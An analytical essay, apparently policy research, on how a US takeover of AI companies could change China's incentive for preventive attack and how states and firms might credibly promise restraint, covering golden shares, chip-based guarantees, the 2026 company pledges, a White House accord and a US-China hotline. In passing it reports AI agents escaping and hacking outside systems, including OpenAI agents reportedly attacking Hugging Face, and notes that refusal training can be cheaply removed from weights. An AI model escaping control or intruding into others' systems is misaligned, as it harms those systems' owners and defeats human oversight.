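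Beijing might see a 5% government stake in OpenAI itself as evidence of state control. American officials have treated 1% golden shares in subsidiaries of Chinese companies that way, even though those shares were mainly for controlling media. Chinese officials would have a better case if Washington adopted the golden shares that Kim describes in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, which would let governments veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk. Such a veto can stop a release but can't make engineers build a weapon, although a government that can stop a company from doing anything else can still put a great deal of pressure on it.

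### What a takeover tells a rival

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide a project to build superintelligence. It would need enormous data centres, electricity, specialized supply chains and hundreds of researchers, all of which foreign intelligence services can watch. They conclude that China would probably notice when the United States came close. Their argument covers any state project, and they don't discuss what China would infer if Washington took over existing companies. But if a state can't hide such a project, it certainly can't hide the seizure or merger of famous companies.

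A takeover completes the first two steps of conversion, because the government then knows what the company has and holds the weights. In the earlier example, an 80% chance at each of the five steps gave a 33% chance of completing them all. With the first two certain, that chance rises to 51%, just above the 50% at which a rival would attack now if it had no later chance to. A takeover could therefore lead the rival to attack even if nobody had decided to use the model for war.

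But the same takeover may drive away the researchers who have to adapt the model. Suppose so many resign that the chance of adapting it falls from 80% to 60%. The total is then 38%, only slightly higher than when the company was independent. Aschenbrenner's plan would require researchers to accept close monitoring and less freedom to leave, and Katzke and Futerman warn that such conditions may deter talented people from joining.

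Britain lost much of a talented staff when it nationalized the jet engine company Power Jets. The engineer Frank Whittle and his partners had founded the company in 1936 to develop his jet engine. The government paid for much of the work and bought the company in 1944 for £135,500. It then restricted Power Jets to research, and in 1946 Whittle and many of his engineers resigned. Britain's jet programme did not suffer much, because other companies, chiefly Rolls-Royce, had already taken over the production of engines.

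The purchase of Power Jets also shows that anyone who waits for a takeover as the sign of conversion may notice it too late. An aircraft with Whittle's jet engine had flown for the Air Ministry in May 1941, and the Royal Air Force received its first jet fighters a few months after the purchase, so conversion was almost complete before the government owned the company. Germany had no reason to react to the purchase, since it was already at war with Britain and had flown its own jet in 1939. The case therefore can't show how a rival at peace would behave, but it does show that a government can convert a private company's invention without buying the company.

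A takeover also gives rivals some evidence of what the government intends, but only some, because Washington might take over a company to stop theft, prevent an accident or save it from bankruptcy, as well as to get a weapon. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington means to turn a company's AI against China within a few years, and that a government with that intention is twice as likely to nationalize as one without it. After a takeover, the analyst's estimate should rise to about 46%. An analyst who follows the American debate might raise it further, because the proposal that reached Congress in 2024 was named after the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

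In a rival government, a takeover may most alarm the people who had believed the company was independent. An officer who regards private firms as an extension of the state already assumes that Washington can use their models, so the takeover would tell him little. It would mainly weaken the moderates, who could have cited a dispute like Anthropic's as a reason to wait.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing defeats itself. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman reply, China has every reason to stop an American project by force. Their whole argument depends on the premise of a decisive advantage, which they assume without defending. A Chinese government that doubted that premise, as Fearon does because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive, would have much less to fear from nationalization,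 and Washington would have less reason to nationalize.

### One target instead of several

In the earlier example of four American companies two months apart, an attack that stopped the leader for a year would set the United States back only two months. If Washington merged the four and the attack stopped the merged project, it would set the country back the whole year.

This greatly changes how much the lagging state would gain from an attack. Suppose a one-year delay would avert the whole loss it fears, and a shorter delay would avert a proportional share. Against the four separate companies, an attack on the leader would avert only a sixth of the 0.30 loss, or 0.05, while the attack itself would lose the state 0.15. No rational government would attack, even if it were certain of conversion. Against the merged project, an attack would avert the full 0.30, so it would be worthwhile whenever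 conversion was more likely than not.

Strict protection against spies tends to require putting the work in a few isolated places, which Katzke and Futerman think would leave a state's AI development more vulnerable to a single military attack. They also expect an attacker to hope that a limited cyber or conventional strike would remove the American lead without starting an unlimited war, a hope that a single project makes more plausible.

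A merger doesn't have to put everything in one place, however. A government that owned the four companies' data centres could keep them all running, store copies of the weights at each, and train every team to continue another's work. It might even do this better than the companies, which have no reason to help a competitor recover. The American and British governments dispersed their aircraft factories in the Second World War partly so that production could survive an attack on any one site. Aschenbrenner's plan would instead put a trillion-dollar cluster and a core team at one location, because the largest training runs work best when the chips are close together.

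In a December 2024 essay, Forethought, a research group in Oxford, considered whether the West should have a single AGI project. It argued that one project would end the race among Western companies and might leave more time for safety work, but might also make China race harder, since Beijing would see a larger and more hostile competitor. A single project would have fewer entry points to defend and more help from the state, but foreign intelligence services would try harder to get into it, and perhaps try sooner. Forethought leaned against a single project mainly because it would put too much power in the hands of a few people. For a rival, the uncertainty about racing matters most. If the merged project only uses the companies' existing lead for safety work, the rival gains time. If it uses the combined resources to go faster, the power shift becomes larger and quicker, and both changes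 strengthen the motive for a preventive attack.

### The months before the guards arrive

Governments protect what they own, or at least what they value. In June 1914, Parliament approved the purchase of a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company for about £2 million. Winston Churchill, the minister responsible for the Royal Navy, had urged the purchase because the navy was changing from coal to oil and wanted a secure supply. The government got two board seats with a veto, which it promised not to use in ordinary commercial business. Critics worried that the purchase would oblige Britain to defend a distant pipeline and would irritate Russia, which had its own zone of influence in northern Persia.

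The war began seven weeks later, before any rival had time to respond to the purchase. That November, after the Ottoman Empire had entered the war, British and Indian troops landed at the head of the Persian Gulf, partly to protect the company's refinery. They did not protect the whole pipeline, and tribesmen friendly to the Ottomans and Germans cut it in February 1915. Repairs took months. Britain would probably have defended its navy's oil whoever owned the company, so the share purchase may have done little to deter an attack.

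An AI project under state control would presumably get better protection than this, including air defences and secure networks. But as the earlier calculation showed, a rival that expects a later attack to become too costly may attack at once. The site is not safe until the protection is finished, and the rival learns from the announcement of nationalization how long it has to attack.

Israel faced a deadline of this kind in 1981. Its government expected Iraq's reactor to start operating within a few months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin gave this as a reason for striking in June. The deadline came from the reactor's start-up rather than from any change in Iraq's defences, but the same reasoning would apply to a rival that expected a data centre to go underground next spring.

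How long the exposed period lasts depends on what the government does first. Vetting researchers and separating networks from the internet might take months, while building hardened data centres would take years. A takeover puts a time limit on a vulnerability that private companies already have. A government could reduce the danger by improving protection at the companies' existing sites before it takes control, and soft nationalization suits this order. The government can require guards, vetting and secure chips under ordinary security rules, so there is no single day on which a rival could say that a company had become a weapons laboratory.

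But gradual steps can also alarm a rival. If it sees protection grow for years without explanation, it may conclude that the government has already taken over the companies in secret. Its frightened officials would then treat each new rule as the last step before they lose their chance to act.

Aschenbrenner argued that if a government project is inevitable, it is better to start early, so that officials have time to build a working organization and secure its secrets before superintelligence arrives. An early start is probably better for peace too. If Washington took over a company while its models were still far from what Beijing feared, China would have many years and several options left, including a project of its own. A takeover in the last months before a breakthrough would leave China no time to respond and no doubt about what was coming. It would also happen when the American government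 was most frightened, and so least likely to explain itself well.

Evidence about how rivals would respond is scarce. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI, in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Its designers explained that a state may feel justified in attacking if no treaty would protect its independence once a rival deploys such a system. Players in a game don't have to live with the consequences of a nuclear war, so the finding probably overstates the danger. Still, it shows that people who study the problem can easily imagine such an attack.

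### One party to bargain with

A rival that wants a deal needs a counterpart that can carry it out, and Washington could do that more easily with one state project than by restraining several companies at once. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, leaving only one project to inspect or stop. She acknowledges that the law's reach is contested. Her design includes thresholds at which the project must halt, a board with authority over new training runs, and a team that develops ways to verify international agreements. A foreign government could at least discuss these provisions with the project.

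Katzke and Futerman have another reason to think a state project would suit arms control. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's finding that states can agree to limit a technology more easily if outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and if it isn't used throughout the economy. Ordinary AI meets neither condition. An inspector at a commercial data centre would see customers' files and trade secrets, and still might not know whether a model was for hospitals or for hacking. A separate project to build superintelligence would be easier to identify and would have no customers. But Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement *not* to build superintelligence, and would use this ease of identification to detect violations. They don't claim that a rival would feel safer once the project existed.

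Their comparison also has a difficulty, because the most likely state project would grow out of companies that already serve hundreds of millions of people. If OpenAI's data centres became part of it, they would still run ChatGPT, and inspectors would face the same problem. A government would have to separate the commercial business from the frontier work before it could offer a rival anything to inspect.

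The founding of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) shows that a government can create a national counterpart without owning it. The US Navy ran most American radio stations during the First World War and wanted to keep them, but Congress refused. In 1919 naval officers learned that General Electric was about to sell its best long-distance transmitters to the British company Marconi. The officers persuaded General Electric to form RCA instead, which bought out Marconi's American business. Foreigners could hold no more than 20% of RCA's shares, its directors had to be American citizens, and a government representative could attend board meetings.

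Britain was an American ally and depended on American loans, so it was never likely to respond with force. Marconi gave up its American subsidiary and signed an agreement with RCA to share transatlantic traffic. In 1921 RCA, Marconi, a French company and Germany's Telefunken agreed to operate radio links with South America jointly, only three years after their countries had been at war. Foreign rivals found RCA easy to do business with, even though the Navy had helped create it. The case suggests that a partial takeover can make bargaining easier. But these companies were dividing a market, and two states that both want to be first to superintelligence have nothing as easy to divide.

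### Why a government might move first

A government may also nationalize because it expects its rival to. Suppose the United States and China each have four AI companies, and every American company has five times the computing power of every Chinese one. If Beijing merged its four, each American company would have only 1.25 times as much computing power as the Chinese project. Washington could restore the ratio to five by merging its own four, but each country would then face a state project instead of a group of companies.

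Katzke and Futerman would call such a situation a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each state would prefer to hold back if the other did, and races only because it expects the other to race. Two of the payoffs in their example seem to be swapped, because as printed, holding back would be the better choice whatever the other state did. With those two switched back, as their argument requires, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is greater than one in nine.

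That seems encouraging, but it depends on how much better mutual restraint is than a race. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would also hold back. A government that expects its companies to win comfortably, or doubts that superintelligence is dangerous, will give restraint the lower value. President Trump, who told *TIME* that regulation could put the companies out of business, probably would too.

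An American takeover would be unmistakable, with lawsuits, votes in Congress and falling share prices. A Chinese one might need only a few meetings between Party officials and willing executives. Chinese leaders can therefore expect some warning, while American officials may believe that the Chinese takeover has already happened. Aschenbrenner thought it likely that the Communist Party would have launched a formidable AGI effort by the time Washington acted. The Review Commission's proposal also presented the matter as a race. If Kyle Chan is right that Beijing mostly wants to spread useful AI through its economy, an American project could provoke the Chinese project it was meant to beat.

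Governments have copied each other's takeovers before, though more slowly. After the First World War, American politicians and oil companies complained that Britain, through Anglo-Persian and its control of former Ottoman territory, was shutting Americans out of the world's oil. In 1920 an American senator proposed a government oil corporation, and Congress passed a law that let officials deny oil leases on public land to companies from countries that excluded Americans. France founded a national oil company in 1924 and later bought a stake in it, and Italy set up a state company in 1926. Wartime shortages would have pushed these governments towards control of oil anyway, so the British example was only part of the cause.

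None of these countries attacked Anglo-Persian to stop the others from gaining an advantage, and they eventually negotiated shares of Iraq's oil. They could respond slowly because Britain's stake gave it a more secure oil supply but not the ability to disarm them. A government that expected a rival's project to reach superintelligence within a year would not have time to found its own company, so imitation would no longer be a substitute for force.

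## Who can promise restraint when companies hold the capability?

When a government owns a dangerous capability, a rival has to believe one promise, that the government won't use its greater strength later. When companies own it, the rival needs promises from both the government and the companies, and neither can promise for the other. A president can promise that American forces will never use AI to disarm China, but the models belong to companies such as OpenAI and Google, which have made no such promise. A company can promise to keep its model out of war, but its government can compel it or find another supplier, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms. New owners or managers can also drop the policy, and a less scrupulous competitor can take so many customers that the company can no longer afford to keep it.

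Suppose a government promises not to use AI against a rival, and its AI companies promise not to supply models for that purpose. For the government to use a company's model against the rival, officials have to break their promise and at least one company has to break its own. If the rival thinks each promise has a 70% chance of lasting, the chance of this happening is 9% with one company, compared with 30% if the government owned the model. With four companies, any of which could supply the model, it is about 23%. But these figures are right only if the promises fail independently. A government frightened enough to break its own promise would also put the most pressure on its companies, and if they always gave way, the chance would be 30% again.

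A promise not to build something is harder to keep, because any one company can break it. If four companies each have an independent 90% chance of respecting a limit, the chance that all of them do is 66%.

### Signals that an aggressive government would also send

Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI would make that easy. They describe two ways to make such a decision believable. Costly signals change the consequences a government faces for making or breaking a promise, while foreclosure guarantees remove its ability to break the promise.

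Patell and Guest use a formal model to show why many costly signals fail. As an invented example, suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 by dominating its rival and a peaceful one would gain nothing. Either would lose 20 if the rival launched a preventive attack. If the rival will hold off only after seeing a gesture that costs 10, both kinds of government will make the gesture, and the rival learns nothing. A gesture that costs 30 is worse, because the peaceful government would rather suffer the attack, while the aggressive one would accept a cost of up to 120 for the chance to dominate later. Patell and Guest conclude that costs a state bears regardless of what it does afterwards are poorly suited to showing restraint.

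A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word works better. In the example, a penalty of 100 would stop even the aggressive government, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind it faced. The usual penalty, a damaged reputation, is probably too small. American voters might forgive a president for breaking a promise to China if the country gained from it. Other governments punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it again, which a dominant state might not mind. Patell and Guest therefore consider deposits. The United States could place many AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its promise.

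Two problems affect all of these signals. The first is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. The promise has to hold even after the state becomes much stronger, when a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change, because new people take office or because the same people become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In 2018, for example, after a change of president, the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran that it had helped to negotiate three years earlier.

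Both difficulties apply to companies too. The threat of losing foreign customers restrains a company less if it expects its next model to earn far more at home. A company's aims can change with a new chief executive or new shareholders, and Anthropic has had public shareholders only since 19 November.

Foreclosure guarantees would avoid both problems if they worked. Such a guarantee might mean that an American AI system lacked the abilities needed to dominate another country, or refused to use them no matter who asked. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. A rival would also have to verify that every system it knew about had the guarantee and that no secret system existed without it. The guarantee would have to carry over to each new model the current one helped to build. It would have to cover weapons that scientists invented with the help of an ordinary research model, which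 might mean blocking a lot of useful science.

Patell and Guest think it would be very hard to make a believable promise to a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it. A rival that doubted either point would need less reassurance, perhaps only enough to tip it against attacking.

### Measures that need a company's consent

Patell and Guest suggest combining many measures, since each is weak alone. They write mainly about what the government should do, arguing that private ownership matters less than it seems. But several of their measures depend on companies.

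| Measure | Who has to act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assurances to rivals, and appointing officials with a record of restraint | The president | The next president has other aims |
| A stronger role for Congress before a first strike | Congress | The strike is too quick or too secret for the law to apply |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | The Pentagon and Congress | It covers a company's AI only once the government has it |
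| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in a model's rules | The company | Someone retrains the model, or a competitor leaves the rule out |
| Chips held abroad as a deposit | The chips' owners, mostly companies | The government takes them back by force |
| Limits built into chips | Chip designers and data centre owners | Older chips don't have them |

The government can take the first three measures without asking any company, but they restrain only the government. They also need careful drafting. For example, a 2014 bill would have made presidents consult Congress before combat operations they expected to last more than a week, but an attack using new AI-derived weapons might take a day and involve no soldiers. Patell and Guest add that tighter rules for secret AI weapons could lead a rival to think such weapons are on the way.

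Writing respect for sovereignty into a model's rules requires the developer's cooperation. Developers publish model specifications, or constitutions, that describe how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow them. A specification could include the United Nations Charter's principle of respect for other states. But American law now gives a company a reason to leave it out. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in September, it counted Claude's refusals against the company and accepted the concern that a model might start refusing requests during an operation. A model trained to refuse to violate another country's sovereignty would face the same objection.

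A company could therefore adopt such a rule safely only if Washington wanted it, and Washington could later ask for a version of the model without it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo this kind of training, so the rule would mean less once the government had a copy of the weights.

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees a similar obstacle to reassuring a rival by leaving American AI open to attack, which would be politically difficult because several private firms own most of the industry. He also advises a country that leads the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. But companies seeking investment gain from making such claims and have much more influence over them than the US government does.

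### A cartel of states and companies

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, propose bringing companies into the agreement. They think arms control for AI itself is hopeless, because outsiders can't tell its military uses from its civilian ones. They would instead make the military uses easy to recognize, so that states could watch them and perhaps limit some of them later.

They take their precedent from rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos in remote places, while the space launchers stood above ground and used liquid fuel. The two changed because military planners wanted missiles that could survive an attack and civilian agencies wanted to lift heavier loads, but the differences also let outsiders tell them apart. Armies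 could likewise run AI on separate hardware and isolated networks, or use models with technical markers that civilian ones lack.

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one dominant state could impose such standards, because AI has few choke points. They also doubt that Washington and Beijing could do so alone, because private firms may matter as much as states. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They argue that companies have joined restrictive groups before to earn higher prices, avoid being shut out of valuable markets and get state help with the cost of compliance. An AI company that broke the standards would risk losing those benefits, which gives it a reason to keep its promise even if its own government would rather it didn't.

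One weakness of the proposal is that a marker shows that a system is military, but not what it can do. In the earlier calculation, visible conversion encourages a lagging government to wait only if it could still stop the conversion without unbearable losses. Otherwise, a clear view of the other side's military AI could frighten it. The markers also suit aircraft and missiles better than hacking tools. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that cyber capabilities are already hard to classify. The PLA can also install a published model on a closed network without telling the company that made it.

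They also assume that the leading powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, and that commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs public. If so, no state would have a large lead to lose or fear, and the cartel would work best when preventive war was already unlikely. Companies don't always publish their breakthroughs promptly. According to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches), Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. A cartel would also need Chinese members, so Washington would have to share a standards club with companies it refuses to sell its best chips to.

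### A promise that governments can keep by themselves

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a different promise, in which the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. He presents this as the opposite of MAIM, the strategy of deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. He thinks such threats lack credibility because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. If a government did take the threats seriously, each side would watch the other with near paranoia.

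His proposal largely avoids the problem of the two promises. It concerns missiles, saboteurs and military hackers, which governments command, so no company has to agree to it. It also applies to the state that might attack, while Patell and Guest's measures apply to the state that might dominate.

A state about to fall behind for good would still have a reason to break the pledge. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. He would also have them gather better intelligence, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and above all build resilience, so that an attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly through many small steps, with no single moment at which one side could impose its will. If he is wrong, the pledge would be most likely to fail as one side approached such a moment, when the danger would be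 greatest.

Private companies would have to pay for some of the resilience, and Mueller expects them to resist protective measures that reduce their efficiency unless they are convinced of the need. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on what counts as an attack. Beijing could argue that a ban on chip exports damages its AI progress more than most sabotage would, while Washington would probably want the pledge to cover the theft of model weights. A company's runaway AI agent might break into a laboratory abroad, which would look like a breach of the pledge even if no official had ordered it.

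### Guarantees built into chips

In *Part III* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a way to make promises that don't depend on continued good intentions. Each AI chip would carry a small extra processor, sealed against tampering, that could let others verify claims about what the chip had done and would do. Two states could use such chips to show that neither was breaking an agreed limit on training. Patell and Guest discuss the same chips as a way to keep dangerous capabilities out of otherwise powerful models.

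The main question is why China should trust a processor designed in America, or America one designed in China. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Experts from both sides could review an existing design or create a new one together, justifying every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that far, each side could build its own processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Doubling the parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10%, which they think buyers could bear.

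Inspectors would also have to oversee production, partly by taking random chips for detailed testing. If they tested one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of 1,000 tampered chips, about a 10% chance if there were 100, and a 0.1% chance if there were only one. Aarne and Petrie point out that copying a powerful model out of the system might require only one compromised device, so they want several other safeguards, including chip tracking and help from intelligence agencies.

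If it worked, such a chip would restrain the company and its government equally, since neither could quietly change it. No other proposal deals so directly with the problem that companies own the capability while governments make the promise. But companies such as Nvidia design the chips, and cloud providers and AI developers have already bought huge numbers without these features. A government would probably have to require the change, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years. Distrust is already evident in China, where the internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any.

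### The companies' pledges of 2026

While researchers were designing these guarantees, American companies began to make promises. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI development. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) says the company has since begun working with such evaluators.

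Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match the commitment. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, a newsletter from early December, that OpenAI has announced it is allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. OpenAI also published figures on how the perplexity of its base models has improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower value means a better model. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #196* that the company asked others to publish the same figures and suggested using them to pace the industry. A foreign government that believed these figures could use them to see how fast American models were improving, but they don't show who is using the models.

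These pledges restrain only the companies that made them. Evaluators can check whether a company tests its models as it claims, but Beijing would want to know whether an intelligence agency has a copy of the newest model. Someone with an employee's access might find out, but could hardly tell a foreign government about classified work. The evaluators' findings are also likely to reassure Americans more than Chinese officials, who would have to trust experts chosen by an American company.

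Amodei's November essay goes further by proposing a law with five elements. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes them as follows:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
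- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- The authorities could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safety.

Anthropic, on its own, moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. It also plans to try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. The Tech Trenches post objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the documents for its share offering, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities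 law is therefore a better check on this promise than anything in the essay.

A slower pace could reduce the motive for a preventive attack whatever the company intended, since a gradual power shift leaves more time for bargaining. If each generation of models took six months to develop and depended on help from the previous one, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to nine months, while a 14-day wait would lengthen it by only about 8%.

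But Amodei wants to slow China as well. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres and act more firmly against distillation. He argues that this would preserve the American lead, giving companies room to be careful. A Chinese planner would see American companies offering to slow down as long as China slows down even more. Anthropic also says it delayed training partly to protect its weights better, which makes it harder for China to keep up by stealing them.

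Chinese commentary has not treated the proposals as restraint. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a Russian state media report relaying China's *Global Times*, describes the September essay mainly as a call to restrict China's development. Neither outlet is neutral, and both may have ignored the essay's parts about safety. Still, a Chinese official is more likely to read the *Global Times* than the essay itself.

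A law would restrain every American developer, not only the willing ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. Even if a law passed, it would limit how companies build models, and a separate law would be needed to limit what the Pentagon does with them. Mandatory government testing would also help officials learn what each company has, which is the first step of conversion. The law might therefore reassure a rival about accidents but make it worry more about war.

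### The White House accord

Several companies made the same promise in the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" of 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Each signing company is to put controls on its models, create an internal team to check them, appoint an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports.

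The accord has no legal force, although President Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In November Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. His point applies to rivals too, since a promise to build carefully fails as soon as one capable company breaks it.

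The most useful part of the accord for a foreign government is probably a clause quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), under which companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Good monitoring and an outside auditor would help a company prove that an intrusion abroad had been an accident. But the clause covers only unintended hacking. If an American agency deliberately used a company's model to break into a Chinese network, the accord would not cover it.

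### The US-China dialogue

The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on that month is the only one of these 2026 promises made with a rival government. On 25 September, after Trump hosted Xi, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei credited the White House with steps to establish the hotline and encourage further cooperation, but mentioned no new agreement.

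Neither government has promised through the hotline to hold back its AI, so the hotline does little about the commitment problem. It could reduce the danger that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. In the earlier example, a lagging government expects a loss of 0.15 if it attacks now. If it waits, it expects a loss of 0.12, plus 0.08 times the chance that it mistakes a runaway agent for a converted weapon. With a 50% chance of such a mistake, the loss from waiting is 0.16 and the government attacks. If the hotline cut the chance to 25%, the loss from waiting would be 0.14 and the government would wait.

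But governments can share over the hotline only what they know, and in July OpenAI itself needed days to establish that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The accord wouldn't speed this up, because reports under its system of controls go to each company's own board. The hotline would be much more useful if companies had to tell their government about an escaped agent within hours.

### Do independent companies reassure a rival more than a state project could?

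The case for independent companies is that they can lose foreign customers if their government uses their models against those customers' countries, whether or not American voters care. They can also refuse a government request in public and give outside experts access. A state project has no foreign customers to lose, and the government that makes promises about the model also controls it. Mueller suggests that even an international group without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to moderate the group. A company with customers in dozens of countries might have a similar but weaker effect.

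The evidence from 2026 only partly supports this view. Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June, and the company could not prevent it. The evaluators' job is to judge safety. The executive who has promised the most restraint also argues for keeping China behind. The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, so one company's refusal didn't deprive the government of AI.

A company's independence delays a government that wants to use its model. That delay can be valuable because, as Patell and Guest point out, a rival may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes. A Chinese planner who expects to catch up within a year could reasonably wait if American companies would take that long to give in. The delay shrinks in a crisis, when the government pushes hardest and companies are most willing to help.

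A state project would give a rival one party to bargain with, but the rival would have little reason to trust its promises without inspection, and the technology for inspecting AI without exposing secrets is still immature. Until that technology is ready, independent companies probably reassure a rival more than a state project would, provided that their government limits its own power over them. Congress could, for example, forbid the president to compel a developer to hand over its model weights without a congressional vote. The government could then make a believable promise about a capability it doesn't own, although Congress could repeal the law in an emergency.

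Chinese companies can offer less of this reassurance, because American planners would seldom hear of a refusal and would have little reason to believe it. These companies can also reassure a rival by publishing their best models, but the export controls on large language models that Beijing proposed in October could remove that reassurance.
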